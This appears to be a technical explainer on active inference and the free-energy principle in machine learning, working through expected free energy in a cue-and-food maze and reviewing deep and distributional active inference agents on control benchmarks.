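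Surprise minimisation could still train a good world model in an environment that keeps disrupting the agent. A Tetris player that survives longer sees more of the game, and an agent that learns to freeze a moving object collects data about freezing it. The result would also depend on where the experimenters tested the models. A model trained in one quiet room may be excellent for an agent that stays there but useless for one that has to leave. A fair comparison would give each agent the same model and the same amount of experience, then test predictions both along the agent's usual path and in places it seldom visits.

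### Free energy as the training loss

The world models in Dreamer-type agents train on a variational free energy, even when the policy seeks surprise. Sekar and colleagues fit theirs by maximising the evidence lower bound, which is free energy with the sign reversed. At each step the loss is

F = KL[q(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) || p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})] − E_q[ln p(o_t | s_t)].

The belief q uses the new image o_t, whereas p is the dynamics model's forecast without it. The divergence between them, called complexity, is small when the forecast was good. The expected log-probability of the image, called accuracy, is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the hidden state. The sum of F over a sequence, averaged over beliefs about earlier states, is an upper bound on the surprise of the images.

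In the stove example, the correct belief of 0.8 that the stove is lit gives a complexity of 0.19 nats and an accuracy of −0.50, so F is again 0.69, the surprise of the reading. The bound depends on giving both terms full weight. If a designer halves the weight on complexity, the total falls to 0.60, which is below the surprise, so it is no longer an upper bound.

The policy optimises something else. Dreamer's policy maximises the task reward that the model predicts, and Plan2Explore's maximises disagreement.

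A similar argument covers some models that never reconstruct images. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder turns each observation into a vector z, called an embedding, and a predictor forecasts it as ẑ from the previous embedding and the action. The loss is

‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × regulariser.

The regulariser, weighted by λ, keeps the embeddings spread out so that the representation doesn't collapse. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) matches the prediction error and the regulariser to the complexity and accuracy terms of free energy. The divergence between two Gaussians with fixed variances is the squared distance between their means, up to scale and a constant, so the prediction error corresponds to complexity. The regulariser takes the place of accuracy by keeping the embedding informative about the observation.

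The match is exact only under certain conditions. The theory assumes that the encoder adds a small, constant amount of noise, which real JEPAs don't do. Without this noise, the information in a continuous embedding would be infinite. The regulariser must also be SIGReg, which checks whether many random one-dimensional projections of the embeddings are Gaussian (bell-shaped), and it must make the embeddings Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. It achieves this exactly only in the limit of unlimited data and projections.

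VICReg, an older regulariser, uses only variances and correlations, so it can overstate how much information the embeddings carry. For example, if the embeddings are spread evenly over a cube, treating them as Gaussian overstates their entropy by 0.18 nats per dimension, or 34 nats for a 192-dimensional embedding. The calculated free energy is then too low by the same amount.

The claim that the SIGReg objective bounds surprise also has a problem. Arnez and Gomez-Villa add ln p(o) to the free energy so that they can replace the decoder with a measure of information. The new total measures only how far free energy exceeds surprise, so ln p(o) has to be subtracted again to recover the bound. For the stove, the new total is 0.19 − 0.19 = 0, although the surprise is 0.69. If p(o) describes a fixed set of data, the added term does not depend on the model's parameters, so both versions still favour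 the same parameters.

The paper is theoretical and has no experiments on whether SIGReg produces better world models. It also extends the comparison to planning and finds counterparts in JEPA agents for all but one term of expected free energy. Distance to a goal corresponds to preferences, and disagreement in an ensemble corresponds to information gain about the model's parameters. According to Arnez and Gomez-Villa, no current JEPA world model calculates the remaining term, which favours plans that lead to a wide variety of future states. It therefore rewards high state entropy, the opposite of SMiRL's reward.

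## Expected free energy worked through in a small maze

Plan2Explore collects data under one reward and solves tasks under another. An active inference agent uses a single score, expected free energy, for both. This score combines how well a plan's likely outcomes match the agent's preferences with how much the agent would learn from them. In a maze small enough to solve by hand, the learning part determines what the agent does first. Researchers still disagree about whether that part follows from the free-energy principle.

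### The maze and the agent's model

The agent starts at the centre of a maze that has a left arm, a right arm and a cue. One arm holds food and the other gives an electric shock. Each arm is equally likely to hold the food, and the cue shows which one does. Once the agent enters an arm, it must stay there and gets the same outcome at every later step. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) simulates a rat in a very similar maze.

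The agent's generative model has four parts, which papers usually label A to D:

- Likelihoods (A) are the probabilities of each observation in each hidden state. Here the cue always points to the food.
- Transitions (B) describe how each action changes the state. The agent moves, but the food stays where it is.
- Preferences (C) say which outcomes the agent should bring about. The log-preferences are 2 for food, 0 for a neutral outcome and −4 for a shock, up to a constant. As probabilities, they are 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002.
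- Priors (D) are the agent's beliefs at the start, here 0.5 for food on either side.

The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It updates its beliefs by minimising variational free energy. If the cue points left, the agent's probability of food on the left rises from 0.5 to 1.
2. It scores each plan by its expected free energy, G.
3. It acts, favouring plans with a low G.
4. It learns by adding what it saw to a set of counts. If the counts for food on the left and right start at 1 and 1, five trials with food on the left make them 6 and 1. The agent then begins the next trial with a belief of 0.86 in the left arm.

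### One step ahead

The score for a plan is

G = −E[ln p(o)] − E[KL[q(s|o) || q(s)]],

where E averages over the observations o that the agent expects from the plan. The preference distribution is p(o), and q(s) and q(s|o) are the agent's beliefs about the hidden state before and after the observation. The first term is the expected surprise under the preferences. The second subtracts the information gain.

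Waiting at the centre gives a neutral outcome and no information. Visiting the cue also gives a neutral outcome, but it reveals which of two equally likely arms has the food, an information gain of ln 2. Entering an arm has an average log-preference of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−4) = −1, which adds 1 to its expected free energy. It also gives an information gain of ln 2, because the agent gets either food or a shock and so learns which arm has the food.

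| Move | Cost under preferences | Information gain | G | Surprise under the agent's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the cue | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Enter an arm | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

After reading the cue, the agent has one move left. The correct arm has a G of −2, waiting has 0 and the wrong arm has 4, so the agent goes to the food.

Many active inference agents choose at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−G). This agent would read the cue 45% of the time, wait 22% of the time and enter each arm 16% of the time. A designer can make the choice less random by multiplying G by a number called the precision. A precision of 4 raises the probability of reading the cue to 91%.

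The last column of the table is for an agent that only minimises surprise under its own forecasts. The cue is equally likely to point left or right, so reading it has a surprise of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which the other agent counts as a benefit. Waiting has a surprise of 0, so this agent waits. Planning further ahead doesn't change its choice, because eating food it fully expects also has a surprise of 0, the same as continuing to wait, and so never makes up for the 0.69 nats from reading the cue.

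### Risk and ambiguity

Expected free energy has a second common form:

G = KL[q(o) || p(o)] + E[H(o|s)].

The divergence, called risk, measures how much the outcomes the agent expects differ from those it prefers. The other term, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would be about the observation, on average, even if it knew the hidden state.

The two forms agree because information gain equals the uncertainty about the observation minus the ambiguity. This equality requires the agent's updated beliefs to match those given by Bayes' rule.

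In Friston and colleagues' maze, the cue was right only 95% of the time. This gives it a risk of −0.69 and an ambiguity of 0.20, so its G is −0.49. The risk is negative, which a true divergence can't be, because the log-preferences leave out a constant that is the same for every move. A display that pointed left or right at random would have the same risk but an ambiguity of 0.69, so its G would be 0 and the agent would have no reason to look at it.

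A third form measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, which can change what the agent does. Suppose the designer gives a log-preference of 0 to every state in which the agent is at the centre or the cue. The agent doesn't know where the food is, so both places have a risk of −0.69. Neither has any ambiguity, because each state always produces the same observation. Waiting and reading the cue therefore score the same, so the agent no longer has a reason to explore.

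The tie arises because two hidden states, food left and food right, look the same from the centre. Equal preferences over states therefore make the view from the centre twice as probable as either reading of the cue. This favours waiting by ln 2, which exactly offsets the value of the information from the cue.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, asked whether one definition can yield all four forms in use. They could recover all four from risk over observations, but only by assuming that the preferred world and the real one share the same likelihoods. This assumption rules out some preferences. In their example, one of two states produces a given observation 60% of the time and the other produces it 40% of the time. A designer who wants the agent to see it 80% of the time would need to give the two states probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible.

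### Does the information term come from free energy?

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) applies variational free energy to the future. Variational free energy is complexity (how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs) minus accuracy (how well those beliefs explain the observation). The agent doesn't have its future observations yet, so the paper averages the free energy over the observations the agent expects and calls the result the free energy of the future.

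Averaged in this way, complexity is the information gain, and its plus sign makes it a penalty. The penalty is sensible for data that have already arrived, because it stops beliefs from moving further than the data justify, but it gives an agent choosing which data to collect a reason to avoid learning. The cue has a complexity of 0.69. The other term is 0, because once the agent knows where the food is, it can explain the reading perfectly. The total is 0.69, the same score that made the surprise minimiser wait.

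The strength of the penalty depends on where the preferences enter. If they apply to observations and the agent's beliefs follow Bayes' rule, as in the formula for G, the complexity cancels. The free energy of the future is then 0 for the cue, the same as for waiting. The direct extension can penalise or ignore information, but it doesn't reward it. Millidge and colleagues showed that expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain, and concluded that the exploratory term is there "by construction".

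They also compared the two quantities as bounds. Variational free energy is never below surprise. With accurate beliefs, expected free energy is never above the expected surprise under the preferences. For the cue, expected free energy is −0.69 and expected surprise is 0. Lowering expected free energy when it is already below expected surprise doesn't bring expected surprise down.

Millidge and colleagues proposed a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, defined as the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants. It keeps the information gain and has a clear meaning, but it also rewards observations that would stay uncertain even if the agent knew the hidden state. A display pointing left or right at random would score −0.69, the same as a perfect cue, so an agent looking one step ahead could choose to watch a noisy television.

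The usual defence of expected free energy is an argument by contradiction. If an agent minimises free energy, it must expect its own plans to minimise free energy too, or it would choose plans that don't. Millidge and colleagues object that this assumes expected free energy is the right measure of future free energy, which is the point in dispute. Friston and colleagues prefer to defend it using the physics of systems that stay in a steady state.

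The dispute is still open. Champion and colleagues concluded in 2026 that nobody has rigorously justified the definition based on risk over observations. A justification exists for the definition based on risk over states, but it recovers only two of the four forms. In the maze, that definition gave the agent no reason to read the cue.

### Building curiosity into the model

Another reply changes the model instead of the objective. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, 2026) adds factors called epistemic priors to the agent's generative model to make informative futures more probable. Minimising ordinary variational free energy on the enlarged model then minimises the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term.

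In the maze, the factor exp(information gain) equals 2 for reading the cue and 1 for waiting, so reading the cue is twice as plausible as waiting under the model, before food or shock is taken into account. Unlike an ordinary prior, this factor depends on the agent's current beliefs, so it falls to 1 for a second reading of the cue.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) found in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that these factors aren't enough for planning. An agent that reasons backwards from having reached its goal may assume good luck, for instance that the food was in whichever arm it entered. They therefore add a planning correction that penalises uncertainty about the agent's actions. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions without the correction or without the epistemic terms. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*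 (2026) extends the approach with a factor that rewards learning how actions change the world.

This work shows that an agent can plan with expected free energy and still minimise only variational free energy. In practice, this lets the same software handle perception, learning and planning. Nuijten chose the factors so that the information term would appear, so the work doesn't show that every agent that minimises free energy has to be curious.

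### Plans that respond to what the agent finds

Standard active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, which undervalues information. For example, when the agent scores the plan "read the cue, then go left", it doesn't know what the cue will show, so it gives the left arm even odds of a shock. Counting the information once gives G = −0.69 + 1 = 0.31. "Read the cue, then go right" has the same score. The best fixed plan is to read the cue and then do nothing, which has a G of −0.69.

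A real agent could read the cue, plan again and go to the food, but its first score would not have included the meal. Friston and colleagues' remedy is sophisticated inference, where the agent also works out what it would believe, and therefore do, after each possible observation. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) uses the following form of the score:

G(action) = −E[ln p(o)] − information gain + E[G(next action)].

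The last term averages over what the agent might see and how it would respond. Whichever way the cue points, the agent would go to the correct arm, which scores −2, so reading the cue scores −0.69 − 2 = −2.69 in total.

The difference matters when gathering information carries a penalty. The next table shows the largest penalty, in the units of the log-preferences, at which each planner would still choose the cue over waiting.

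| Planner | Highest acceptable cost of the cue |
|---|---|
| Preferences only, one step ahead | 0 |
| Expected free energy, one step ahead | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy, fixed two-step plans | 0.69 |
| Preferences only, recursive | 2.00 |
| Expected free energy, recursive | 2.69 |

Friston and colleagues ran this test with a cue that carried a penalty of 1. The rat that looked one step ahead stayed at the centre in every trial and learned nothing, while the rat that looked two steps ahead read the cue and found the food.

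The fourth row shows that a recursive planner values the cue even without an information term, because the cue leads to food. In this maze, planning ahead matters more than the information term, which is most useful when the benefit lies beyond the planning horizon or when the agent is learning for tasks it doesn't have yet.

It can also make the agent give up too much for information. If reading the cue lowers the total log-preference by 2.5, reading it and then eating gives a total of −0.5. Waiting is better, but the recursive agent still reads the cue. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that expected free energy makes an agent seek more information than its task requires.

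Looking further ahead can also keep an agent exploring for longer. In the basic simulation, which had no penalty for consulting the cue, the food was nearly always on the left. The one-step rat stopped consulting the cue at trial 10 and the two-step rat at trial 16. The small maze has a similar pattern. If the agent believes the food is on the left with probability b, going left has an average log-preference of 6b − 4 per step. The one-step agent goes straight there once b exceeds 2/3. The two-step agent compares spending two steps in the left arm with reading the cue and then getting one guaranteed meal, so it waits until b exceeds 5/6. With counts that start at 1 and 1, the one-step agent switches after two trials and the two-step agent after five.

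*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) tests whether the benefit comes from the tree search or from letting later actions depend on what happens. In its Reactivity Maze, a cue shows which location is the goal, but reading it moves the agent to one of five places at random. The correct next move depends on where the agent lands, so a move chosen in advance reaches the goal only one time in five. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it, such a move averages −0.6, compared with the reward of 0.33 for taking a safe exit.

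Sophisticated inference solved the maze, as did a method without tree search that combined epistemic priors with state-dependent actions. Methods with only one of these two features failed. The failure without epistemic priors is partly due to the test's design. Those planners let later actions depend on the goal's location whether or not the agent had read the cue, so reading it added little value to a plan. A reward-only planner that tracked what the agent would know at each future step would not have this problem.

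### How much is a nat worth?

Supporters often say that expected free energy removes the need to tune an exploration bonus. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) proved a precise version of this in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*. In problems like the maze, where the agent makes some observations and then commits, minimising the recursive score is the same as maximising reward plus information gain, with a weight of exactly 1 on each nat.

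They compared this weight with others in five environments. A weight of 1 earned the most reward in two of them, and 0.5 in the other three. With the fixed weight, the agent explored too much in a test where the penalty for a wrong choice was no larger than the reward for a right one. The fixed weight worked well in the Tiger problem, where an agent listens at two doors before opening one and the penalty for a mistake is ten times the reward for a success. The information term helped most when the agent had several observations to choose from. On an 8-by-8 grid called Tileworld, it raised the success rate from 2.5% to 66.5% with the same planning horizon.

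The designer still has a choice when the weight is fixed, because they set the scale of the preferences. If all the log-preferences in the maze were ten times larger, food would be worth 20 and the cue would still provide 0.69 nats of information. The most the agent would give up for the cue, beyond what the cue gains it in food, would fall from 35% of the value of a meal to 3%. Scaling up the preferences therefore has the same effect as reducing the information bonus.

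*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Da Costa and colleagues that uses the same scaling. As preferences grow without limit, recursive planning with expected free energy gives the best possible behaviour over any finite horizon, while fixed plans are guaranteed to do so only one step ahead. In that limit, the information term can do little more than break ties.

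### The cost of looking ahead

The number of fixed plans grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ plans, or about a million. A recursive planner also branches on what it observes. If each action can lead to two observations, the full tree has 8¹⁰ branches, or about a billion.

Friston and colleagues prune the search tree by stopping at any action or outcome with a probability below 1/16. This can save a lot of computation, but the agent then ignores what might follow a rare accident. How far ahead the agent looks still matters. In an 8-by-8 maze with unpleasant squares, their rat got stuck behind a barrier when it looked three steps ahead, but found the shortest route to the centre when it looked four steps ahead.

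Another option is to work backwards from the end and store the results in a table. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes such a method, in which the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of steps, states and actions. When the state is hidden, however, the table must have an entry for every belief the agent might hold. An agent that rounds its belief about each yes-or-no fact to the nearest 0.1 has 11² = 121 combinations to store for two facts, and about 26 billion for ten.

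### Exploring to learn the model

So far the agent has known how its maze works and has been uncertain only about where the food is. For an agent that has to learn a world model, the important kind of information gain is about the model's parameters. Active inference papers call this kind of gain novelty.

Friston and colleagues tested expected free energy on a rat that did not know which squares of the 8-by-8 maze gave a shock. With no preferred location and 64 moves, the rat visited nearly every square. When they removed the information term, the rat returned to its starting square after one move and stayed there. In a further test, the rat also preferred to be near the centre. After four visits to the maze, it had learned enough to plan the shortest safe path.

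The novelty formula is an approximation that fails when the agent has seen very little. For each outcome, it is half the difference between 1/a and 1/a₀, where a is the count for that outcome and a₀ is the total count. The rat began with a count of 1/64 for each of two outcomes, safe and shock, so the formula gives an unvisited square a novelty of ½ × (64 − 32) = 16 nats. After one visit, the expected value falls to 0.48. An observation with two possible outcomes can't provide more than 0.69 nats, so the formula greatly overstates the value of a first visit. This encourages thorough coverage when there is nothing else to do, but the rat's preferences for safe and unpleasant squares were 1 and −1, so 16 nats would outweigh almost any goal.

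### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Someone has to specify an active inference agent's preferences, and *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares this to designing a reward function. The paper tests four ways of doing it on a 3-by-3 grid. The agents start in one corner, have to reach the opposite corner in four moves, and do not know in advance what their moves will do. Six of the 256 possible plans succeed.

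A hard goal puts nearly all the preference on one square, while a soft goal spreads it according to distance. With goal shaping, the designer also marks out a route by giving a separate target for each step. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

All the agents with hard, shaped goals succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped goals learned more slowly and occasionally failed. Without shaping, performance fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents succeeding in most episodes. The agents without shaping learned more about how the grid worked and eventually found all six routes. A detailed goal therefore improved task performance but led to a narrower world model.

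Performance falls because an agent that has rarely tried a plan is unsure where it leads, and an uncertain plan can have a lower risk than one that certainly leads to a wrong square. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each other square. A plan that certainly leads to a wrong square has a risk of 4.61 for that step, while a plan that is equally likely to lead to any of the nine squares has a risk of 1.91. Over four steps, the totals are as follows.

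| Preferences | Known route to the goal | Plan with unknown results |
|---|---|---|
| The final goal at every step | 13.90 | 7.62 |
| A separate target for each step | 0.33 | 7.62 |

Without shaping, the successful route looks worse because the agent spends three of the four steps away from the goal. Torresan and colleagues point out that this gives the agent another reason to explore, although it comes from the goal term and not the information term. Their agents still reached the goal fairly often, partly because they summed the support for each action across all plans instead of following the best plan.

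### An agent that prefers to keep its options open

If goals are hard to specify, a designer might try to specify almost none. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, gave an active inference agent equal preferences for all states except running out of energy. They compared it with an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for keeping many future actions and states open. In their version, only the variety of actions counted. Because an agent with no energy can't move, the maximum occupancy agent avoids starving without an explicit preference for staying alive.

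Both agents moved around a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and a meal restored up to 15. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it.

The active inference agent mostly stayed near one source, while the maximum occupancy agent travelled between them. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made the fairest comparison at a precision of 0.8, where the two agents survived for about the same time and chose their actions with similar randomness. The maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent.

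Higher precision helped the active inference agent survive but made it explore less. As precision rose from 0.5 to 10, the entropy of the squares it visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over 15 squares to one over two. It did not match the other agent's combination of long survival and wide exploration at any setting.

Ambiguity helps to explain why the agent stayed. Away from a source, its reading of that source is wrong half the time, so total ambiguity is 1.39 nats per step in the open and 0.69 at either source. Staying at a source also keeps providing information, because the food there has a 20% chance of appearing or disappearing at each step. In the version where visits don't use up the food, each check provides 0.50 nats of information. Because this information soon goes out of date, an information-gain term can keep an agent in one place, much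 as a noisy television can keep an agent rewarded for prediction error watching it.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely in richer worlds where uncertainty is spread over many hidden variables, but tested only the small grid. Their agents also had a correct model from the start, so they could not learn anything lasting about how the world worked by travelling.

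## Active inference with neural networks: simulated control and a robot arm

The maze agents stored every probability in a table, and the simplest of them scored every plan. A robot with a camera cannot do either. A colour image of 64 by 80 pixels contains 15,360 numbers, so a table with a row for every possible image would be too large to build. Joint angles vary continuously, so there are infinitely many plans even one step long.

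Researchers apply active inference to such problems by replacing the tables with neural networks and searching for a good plan without scoring every possible one. They call this approach deep active inference.

| In the maze | In larger problems |
|---|---|
| Table of observation probabilities | A decoder network that predicts the image from a hidden state |
| Table of transitions | A dynamics network that predicts the next state |
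| Bayes' rule | An encoder network that estimates the hidden state from the image |
| Hand-written preferences | A task reward, a goal image or examples of success |
| A score for every plan | Sampled plans, tree search or a trained policy |

The networks usually train by minimising variational free energy, as Dreamer's world model does. A deep active inference agent may therefore have much the same world model as an ordinary model-based agent. If it performs well, the reason may be its world model rather than the way it scores plans.

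### Three ways to avoid scoring every plan

A sampling agent draws a few hundred plans at random, scores them, and draws new ones close to the best. Tree search mainly extends the plans that look promising. With a trained policy, the heavy computation happens during training, when the network learns which actions tend to have a low expected free energy. The agent then needs only one pass through the network to act.

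*Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (2021) credits Kai Ueltzhöffer with the first version of active inference that scaled up, in 2018. Ueltzhöffer improved a policy by trying many variations of it in parallel simulations. Beren Millidge trained a policy network in 2019, but his doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), suggests that planning with a learned model is perhaps closer to the original theory, since the maze agents also evaluate future plans explicitly.

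### The free energy of the expected future

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, took the planning route, with sampled plans. They replaced expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, which for a given plan is

F̃ = KL[q(o, s, θ | plan) || p(o, s, θ)].

Here q is the agent's forecast of its observations o, the states s and the model parameters θ if it follows the plan. The distribution p is a "biased" model, in which the outcomes the agent should bring about are likely. If only the observations are biased, the score splits into two parts:

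F̃ ≈ E[KL[q(o|s, θ) || p(o)]] − information gain.

The first part measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second gives credit for what the agent would learn about the states and parameters.

In the experiments, the agent's preference over task reward is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the highest reward available in the environment. The reward network's prediction is also a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence between the two is half the squared difference between the highest reward and the predicted reward. If the highest reward is 1, the divergence is 0.5 nats for a step with a predicted reward of 0, and zero for a step with a predicted reward of 1.

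The first consequence of these choices is that information can easily outweigh reward when rewards are small. If the highest reward is 1, a step that gives no reward but 0.69 nats of information scores −0.19. This is lower, and therefore better, than the score of 0 for a step that gives the highest reward but no information. If the highest reward were 10, a step with no reward would add 50 nats to the score, more than any realistic amount of information could offset. The fixed standard deviation therefore determines how much reward counts relative to information, as the scale of the preferences did in the maze.

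The experiments also can't show whether the new objective is better than expected free energy. The two objectives differ only by the uncertainty that would remain about the outcome if the agent knew the state and parameters. With a fixed standard deviation of 1, that uncertainty is always 1.42 nats per step, so both objectives rank plans in the same order.

### The ensemble and the planner

The agents observed the true state of the simulation, so all the information gain concerned the parameters of the dynamics model. To estimate this gain, Tschantz and colleagues trained several dynamics networks on different batches of the data, as in the disagreement methods. Each network predicts the mean and width of a bell curve over the next state. The information gain is the entropy of the networks' average forecast minus the average entropy of their separate forecasts.

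As with the disagreement reward, the gain is zero when all the networks make the same forecast, even a very uncertain one. If half of them predict one outcome and half predict a very different one, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Unlike Plan2Explore's reward, the gain is also positive when the networks predict the same average outcome but different amounts of noise.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method, a search algorithm from the 1990s. At every step it works as follows:

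1. Draw 700 plans of 30 actions from a bell curve over plans.
2. Score them with the ensemble.
3. Move the bell curve to fit the best 70.
4. Repeat until there have been seven rounds, then take the first action and start again.

The agent thus scores 4,900 plans before each action. With this shortcut, the search may miss a good plan that is unlike any of its first few samples.

### What the information term contributed

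Tschantz and colleagues started each agent with one episode of random actions and retrained its networks after every episode. They averaged the results over five random seeds, or four for the ant maze.

| Task | Reward | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | Reward only; high-variance seeking plus reward | Best performance after one trial; the others failed on average |
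| Catching a ball in a cup | 1 for a catch, otherwise 0 | The same two agents | All similar after about 20 episodes |
| Cheetah running and flipping | Depends on speed | SAC after 100 episodes | Substantially higher scores |
| Ant maze | None | Random actions | Covered more of the maze |

The mountain car is the most informative test. The reward-only agent had the same networks and planner as the full agent and lacked only the information gain. It stayed in the region that random actions can reach, while the full agent searched almost the whole range of positions and speeds, so the information term caused the wider search. Unlike the 2009 simulation, this experiment needed no specially shaped training landscape, only the reward and the preference for it.

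Catching the ball required no such help, because random actions reach the reward often enough. The cheetah results are harder to credit to active inference, because SAC is model-free and model-based agents generally need less experience. The 2018 model-based method by Chua and colleagues, which supplied the ensemble approach, would have been a fairer baseline. Random actions are a weak baseline for the ant maze.

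Even the mountain-car result is better evidence for rewarding information gain than for the free-energy principle. Tschantz and colleagues cite several earlier reinforcement learning methods that also reward it. Their contribution was to derive information gain and the task reward from one objective, which gave good results without a separately tuned exploration bonus.

Work with images was less successful at first. *Deep Active Inference for Pixel-Based Discrete Control* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play a car-racing game from screen images but did not match other methods that use world models. Champion and colleagues found that only the agents that maximised reward could solve dSprites, a task with simple images.

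### Distributional Active Inference

By 2026 the most successful combination of active inference and reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks no longer used a world model. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues presented it in *Distributional Active Inference* at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper opens by saying that earlier attempts had mostly rediscovered familiar exploration bonuses, such as information gain, and that active inference had brought no major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods.

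Akgül and colleagues combine active inference with distributional reinforcement learning. The return of an action is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted. An ordinary agent estimates the average return, while a distributional agent estimates the probability distribution of returns. If an action leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the ordinary agent learns the average, 5. The distributional agent learns points in the distribution called quantiles, such as 0 at the 25th percentile and 10 at the 75th.

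An agent learns a quantile by treating errors in the two directions differently. For the quantile τ, an error u, the observed return minus the estimate, costs

ℓ(u) = (|u| + (2τ − 1)u) / 2.

At τ = 0.9, an estimate that is 1 too low has a loss of 0.9, and one that is 1 too high has a loss of 0.1. The estimate therefore converges to the value that nine in ten returns fall below.

### Removing the transition model

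The derivation starts from a world model with an encoder, a dynamics model and a decoder. Akgül and colleagues treat the agent's prior preferences as an intervention that replaces the model's own distribution of observations with the preference distribution. Observations set from outside the model carry no evidence about the hidden states, so the score for a plan reduces to the expected log-preference of its outcomes.

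This simplification also removes the information gain, so in the small maze, reading the cue would score the same as waiting. Defenders of expected free energy would dispute the simplification, since their version keeps the link between observations and beliefs that produces the information gain.

Of the three remaining terms, the first fits the dynamics model to the transitions the agent has seen, the second is the expected log-preference, and the third rewards a varied choice of actions. Akgül and colleagues make the probability of a preferred future proportional to the exponential of its return. This is the translation between preferences and rewards from the dark-room debate, applied to whole futures. With this choice, the expected log-preference equals the expected return, up to a constant.

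An agent with this objective only needs to predict its return, not which future will produce it. A dynamics model assigns probabilities to futures, and computing the return of each one gives a distribution over returns, called a push-forward. Many dynamics models have the same push-forward. For example, if a robot earns the same return whether it passes a pillar on the left or the right, models that assign different probabilities to each side can still give the same return distribution. An agent that learns this distribution directly can ignore which side the robot takes.

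It learns that distribution from experience, one transition at a time. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1, arrives in a new state and estimates one quantile of the return from there at 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the previous state is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. The environment supplies the new state, so the agent doesn't have to predict it.

The theory also explains why compressing the state might speed up learning. In ordinary distributional learning, each update multiplies the error by at most the discount factor. Passing states through an encoder and a decoder multiplies this factor by two numbers, which measure how much each can stretch distances. If the encoder halves all distances and the decoder preserves them, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.495. If the decoder has to double the distances again to recover the original states, the factor stays at 0.99. The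 deep-learning version of the algorithm trains only a policy and return estimators, with no decoder, so its experiments don't show which case applies.

### Scores on 19 control tasks

Akgül and colleagues first tested a small table-based version on a grid where only one dimension matters. The agent has to move against a current towards a distant goal. On a 20-by-20 grid, it sees 400 positions but only 20 distinct situations. On larger grids, a model-based agent and an ordinary distributional agent stopped solving the task, while the new agent performed as well as before. Without the redundant dimension, the three behaved similarly at long distances. The researchers designed this grid to suit their method, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

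The main tests covered seven tasks with soft robots, seven with standard simulated robots and five that agents learned from images. The baselines were DSAC, which Akgül and colleagues describe as the best distributional method for continuous control; DRND, a method built for exploration; and, for the image tasks, DrQ-v2. They also built DTD3, their own agent without the active inference component. The table shows average final scores on six of the tasks.

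| Task | DSAC | DTD3 (ablation) | Distributional active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robot climbing stairs | 0.97 | 5.08 | 8.35 |
| Soft robot catching a box | −3.58 | −3.27 | −2.22 |
| Dog running | 184.7 | 260.4 | 382.3 |
| Walker running | 736.5 | 636.8 | 730.1 |
| Quadruped running, from images | 733.7 | 796.2 | 833.0 |
| Cheetah running, from images | 881.0 | 814.8 | 859.8 |

The new agent had the highest average on 12 of the 19 tasks and beat the ablation on 17, though several margins were tiny. It needed about 12% more computing time than the ablation. The researchers ran each image task five times and the others ten times, more than most studies in this field.

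These are strong baselines among methods without a world model, but the comparison with world-model agents is more limited. After a million steps on the five image tasks, the agent scored higher than DreamerV3 on three and lower on two. On the running quadruped, for instance, it scored 813 against DreamerV3's 617. The paper does not compare the agent with TD-MPC2, the planning agent from the study with mice.

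### What remains of the free-energy idea

The ablation shows that the added component helps, but the component is small. The network outputs an estimate for each quantile and two further numbers, which describe how large the errors are likely to be. Leaving out constants, and using an approximation that is close for the values the agent allows, the training loss is

ln σ + ℓ(u) / σ,

where σ is the error scale the network predicts. For an error that costs 1, the loss is 1.00 if σ is 1, 2.40 if σ is 10 and 7.70 if σ is 0.1. The network pays for overconfidence and also for excessive caution. This is the surprise of the return under a model that sets its own scale, so something of the free-energy principle does survive: the agent minimises surprise about how much reward it will get. It does so as a training loss, and its policy still maximises reward.

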